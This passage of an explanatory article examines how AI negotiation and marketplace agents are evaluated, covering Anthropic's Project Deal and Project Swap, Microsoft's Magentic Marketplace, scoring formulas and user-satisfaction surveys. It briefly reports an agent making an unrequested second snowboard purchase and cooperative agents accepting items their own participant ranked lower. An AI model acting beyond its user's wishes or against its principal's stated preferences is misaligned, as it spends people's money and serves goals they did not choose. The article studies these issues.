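Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about their participants (the first part of the loss in the formula above). In this market, better interviews would probably have helped more than better bargaining. That might be different in a salary negotiation, where the employee obviously wants more money and the hard part is getting it.

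The researchers then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model made more difference than the instructions. The following figures come from *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish news report. The experiment had 201 participants. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and half to help everyone get a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Upgrading from Haiku to Opus improved the result by about 0.12, six times as much.

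This is better evidence than Project Deal's, because the researchers set the instructions themselves and repeated the trading many times. However, it doesn't separate understanding the chat from trading, since a stronger model may do both better. To separate them, researchers could have one model turn the chat into a ranking and another trade using that ranking, then vary the two models independently.

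### Whose interests the agent should serve

According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), some of the cooperative agents knowingly accepted a book that their own participant had ranked lower so that everyone would get one. A score based only on each person's ranking counts this as a loss, but some people would approve of it. One Project Deal participant told Claude that he was trading with colleagues and wanted them to think of him as nice.

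Human representatives work under rules about such conflicts. Colliander reports that the Project Swap researchers give the example of American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need certification and a test of whether they have understood their client. Most negotiation benchmarks do not test this understanding.

In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers press a client's case while respecting a fair outcome. The company had also considered having users sign a document that sets out the agent's task and rules, and was weighing how often an agent should check with its user during a negotiation. Checking once would have prevented the purchase of the second snowboard, but an agent that asks about every $3 purchase saves its user little effort.

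### Invented customers and exact scores

Both of these experiments used Anthropic's models and employees. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025), a study led by Microsoft, simulated a market with invented customers, which let the researchers score every purchase exactly. Each customer wanted one to three items from a Mexican restaurant, or services from a contractor, along with one or two features such as outdoor seating. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by agents. A customer's agent searched for businesses, questioned their agents and paid for the proposal it chose.

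The customer's gain from a purchase was

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

where *P* is the price, *V* is what it is worth to the customer to get everything they asked for, and *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The researchers set *V* at twice the average price of the items. If a meal usually costs $11, then *V* is $22, and a customer who pays $10 for the right meal gains $12. A customer who pays $10 at a restaurant without the live music they asked for loses $10. Overpaying by $2 costs the customer $2, while missing one requirement costs $22. By design, then, this score rewards finding the right business far more than haggling.

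When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total gain for customers. The models did worse with an ordinary keyword search, though the leading commercial ones still beat a rule of buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right menu.

Increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced the customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could see. They also strongly tended to accept the first proposal they received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. Bansal and colleagues suggest that these problems compound each other, because an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to receive a poor proposal first.

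These models were from 2025, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so stronger models may choose better. In an open market, an agent can bargain well with a business it should never have contacted. A two-party benchmark can't detect this weakness because it assigns the agent a counterpart.

The total also covers only the customers, so it measures how well the agents served them, not how well the market worked for everyone.

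### Whether benchmark rankings carry over

Opus did better than Haiku in both of Anthropic's experiments, as expected from the earlier finding that more capable models take more from weaker ones. But almost any test of general ability would also rank Opus 4.5 above Haiku 4.5, so the result can't show whether a negotiation benchmark predicts anything that a general one doesn't.

Predictions about closely matched models would be more informative, but benchmark results for such models conflict. In PieArena, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first in one scenario and eleventh in another, and GPT-5 claimed more than students did when negotiating a price but not when negotiating a job offer.

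A direct test would randomly assign several models with known benchmark scores to real users, then check whether the higher-ranked models got better results. It would have to be large, since Project Deal needed 782 transactions to detect a difference of $2.68 with moderate confidence. Detecting a difference half that size with the same confidence would take about four times as many transactions, more than 3,000, and the gaps between leading models may be even smaller.

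The test would also need to measure what "better" means for each user. If the researchers measured only prices, they might confirm that a benchmark predicts how well agents bargain and still not know which agent people should use.

### Satisfaction as a substitute for a score

Another way to judge the result is to ask people whether they are happy with it. Their satisfaction can reflect things that the price leaves out, such as whether they wanted the item, whether the agent was rude to a colleague, and the benefit of not having to haggle. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue that demand for AI agents will depend partly on how users trade off the quality of decisions against the effort they save. A user who pays $2 too much but saves an hour may be right to be satisfied.

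In Project Deal, however, satisfaction was a poor guide to who had the better bargainer. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku. These averages give no sign that people noticed the difference between the models. They don't mean that every deal seemed fair, however, since deals that seem unfair in opposite directions cancel out.

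Participants also ranked the four sets of deals their agents had made, without knowing which set was real or which model had made it. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result. If the model made no difference to people's preferences, a split at least this uneven would occur about 35% of the time. The result would have been statistically significant if at least 20 of the 28 had preferred Opus.

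Anthropic says that the people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. That fairly describes the survey, but only 52 of the 69 participants finished it in full, and a sample this small could have missed a real effect. The estimated difference in satisfaction was 0.22 points on a seven-point scale, with a margin of error of about half a point, so Opus could have raised satisfaction by as much as 0.7 points.

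People might also rank the results differently from the prices because they care more about which items they get. The average participant took part in about five deals in the real market, so an advantage of $2.50 per deal comes to roughly $13. Someone could reasonably give that up for a set of purchases that included a book they had wanted for years. Some of the 11 who preferred Haiku's results may have overlooked nothing and simply got things they liked better.

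Outside an experiment, the disadvantage would be harder to notice. Project Deal's participants could compare four results, but an ordinary user sees one price and doesn't know what another agent would have negotiated. Users could therefore be highly satisfied while steadily losing money, especially if they have little idea of the going rate. Michelle Vaccaro, who ran the MIT competition, told the Financial Times that capable agents could help people who have never been able to afford a representative, but could also widen gaps in bargaining power if the best agents go mainly to the people with the most resources. Satisfaction surveys could miss those wider gaps.

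Researchers could get something closer to a score by measuring what people would actually pay. In one method, which economists have used since the 1960s, a participant states the most they would pay for an item. The experimenter then draws a price at random, and the participant buys at that price if it is no higher than the figure they gave. Participants do best by answering truthfully, because overstating the figure risks paying too much and understating it risks missing a good purchase. A similar procedure works for sellers.

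Nobody could do this for all 500 or more items listed in Project Deal, but doing it for a random sample would be enough to estimate the surplus from the agents' deals. Researchers could then compare those estimates with the participants' satisfaction. If the two were closely correlated, later studies could rely on the cheaper satisfaction survey. If they weren't, researchers could use the sampled items to find out whether people were failing to notice bad prices or valuing something the prices didn't reflect.
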